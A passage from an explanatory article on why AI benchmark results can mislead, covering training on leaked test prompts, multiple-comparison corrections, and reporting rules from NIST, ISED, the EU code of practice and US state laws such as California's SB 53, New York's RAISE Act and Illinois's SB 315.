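The other weakness is that a sealed test may not stay sealed, because a developer who runs the model on its servers receives every prompt. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena points out that this benchmark has only 500 prompts and an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to its own leaderboard. A cautious outsider would still forbid the developer to log the prompts, or would run the model on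 separate machines.

**Mandatory corrections** are the weakest of the four rules on their own. They are easy for the developer to apply and produce a number that looks rigorous, but if they use the wrong number of tests, the error rate in the example is 39%. They work when combined with a full list of tests, but they reduce power. A real improvement of three standard errors would pass a correction for 20 tests about half the time, but a correction for 400 tests only about 20% of the time. That loss may be acceptable for announced improvements, but not for possible harms.

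### What standards and laws require

Current guidance emphasises better reporting of each result over an account of the whole search. In January 2026, NIST published draft benchmark guidelines, NIST AI 800-2, which cover choosing and running benchmarks and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary. According to the Princeton researchers, the draft includes practices on statistical uncertainty, sharing evaluation data and qualifying claims. It suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual test items as well as averages, and treats releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice.

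Item-level results would help with subgroup reporting, because readers could define their own subgroups and calculate their own intervals. They could also detect when a developer had merged a weak language with several strong ones. But they could do this only for the evaluations the developer chose to share.

ISED's minimum for a good report includes the evaluation's purpose, the method, the model's settings, the statistical uncertainty and any conflicts of interest. It calls for confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has an interval from 74% to 89%. Such an interval does not account for the selection of results, and ISED does not call for evaluators to disclose how many evaluations they ran.

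The International Network's guidance is narrower in scope. It deals mainly with tests of what a model can do and excludes both red-teaming and tests of how a model tends to behave, so it doesn't cover many of the safety results in a system card. It briefly mentions a stricter standard, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. These requirements concern the quality of each evaluation. A lucky result might fail the reproducibility requirement if someone repeats the test on new prompts, but a well-run evaluation chosen from several that disagree, such as the four agent benchmarks, could meet all three.

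The American state laws focus on serious risks and accidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. These rules make public some unfavourable evidence that developers might prefer to omit. But a summary need not list every evaluation behind it, and a higher failure rate in Swahili would rarely amount to a catastrophic risk.

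New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires published frameworks and shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. Incident reports have one advantage over system cards because the developer does not choose which incidents occur. But they come only after something has gone wrong, and a modest increase in one group's failure rate may never produce an incident that anyone recognises.

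Illinois's SB 315 comes closest to addressing the missing count. From 2028, it will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits. An auditor with access to internal records could compare the evaluations a company ran with those it published, if the audit covers the system card.
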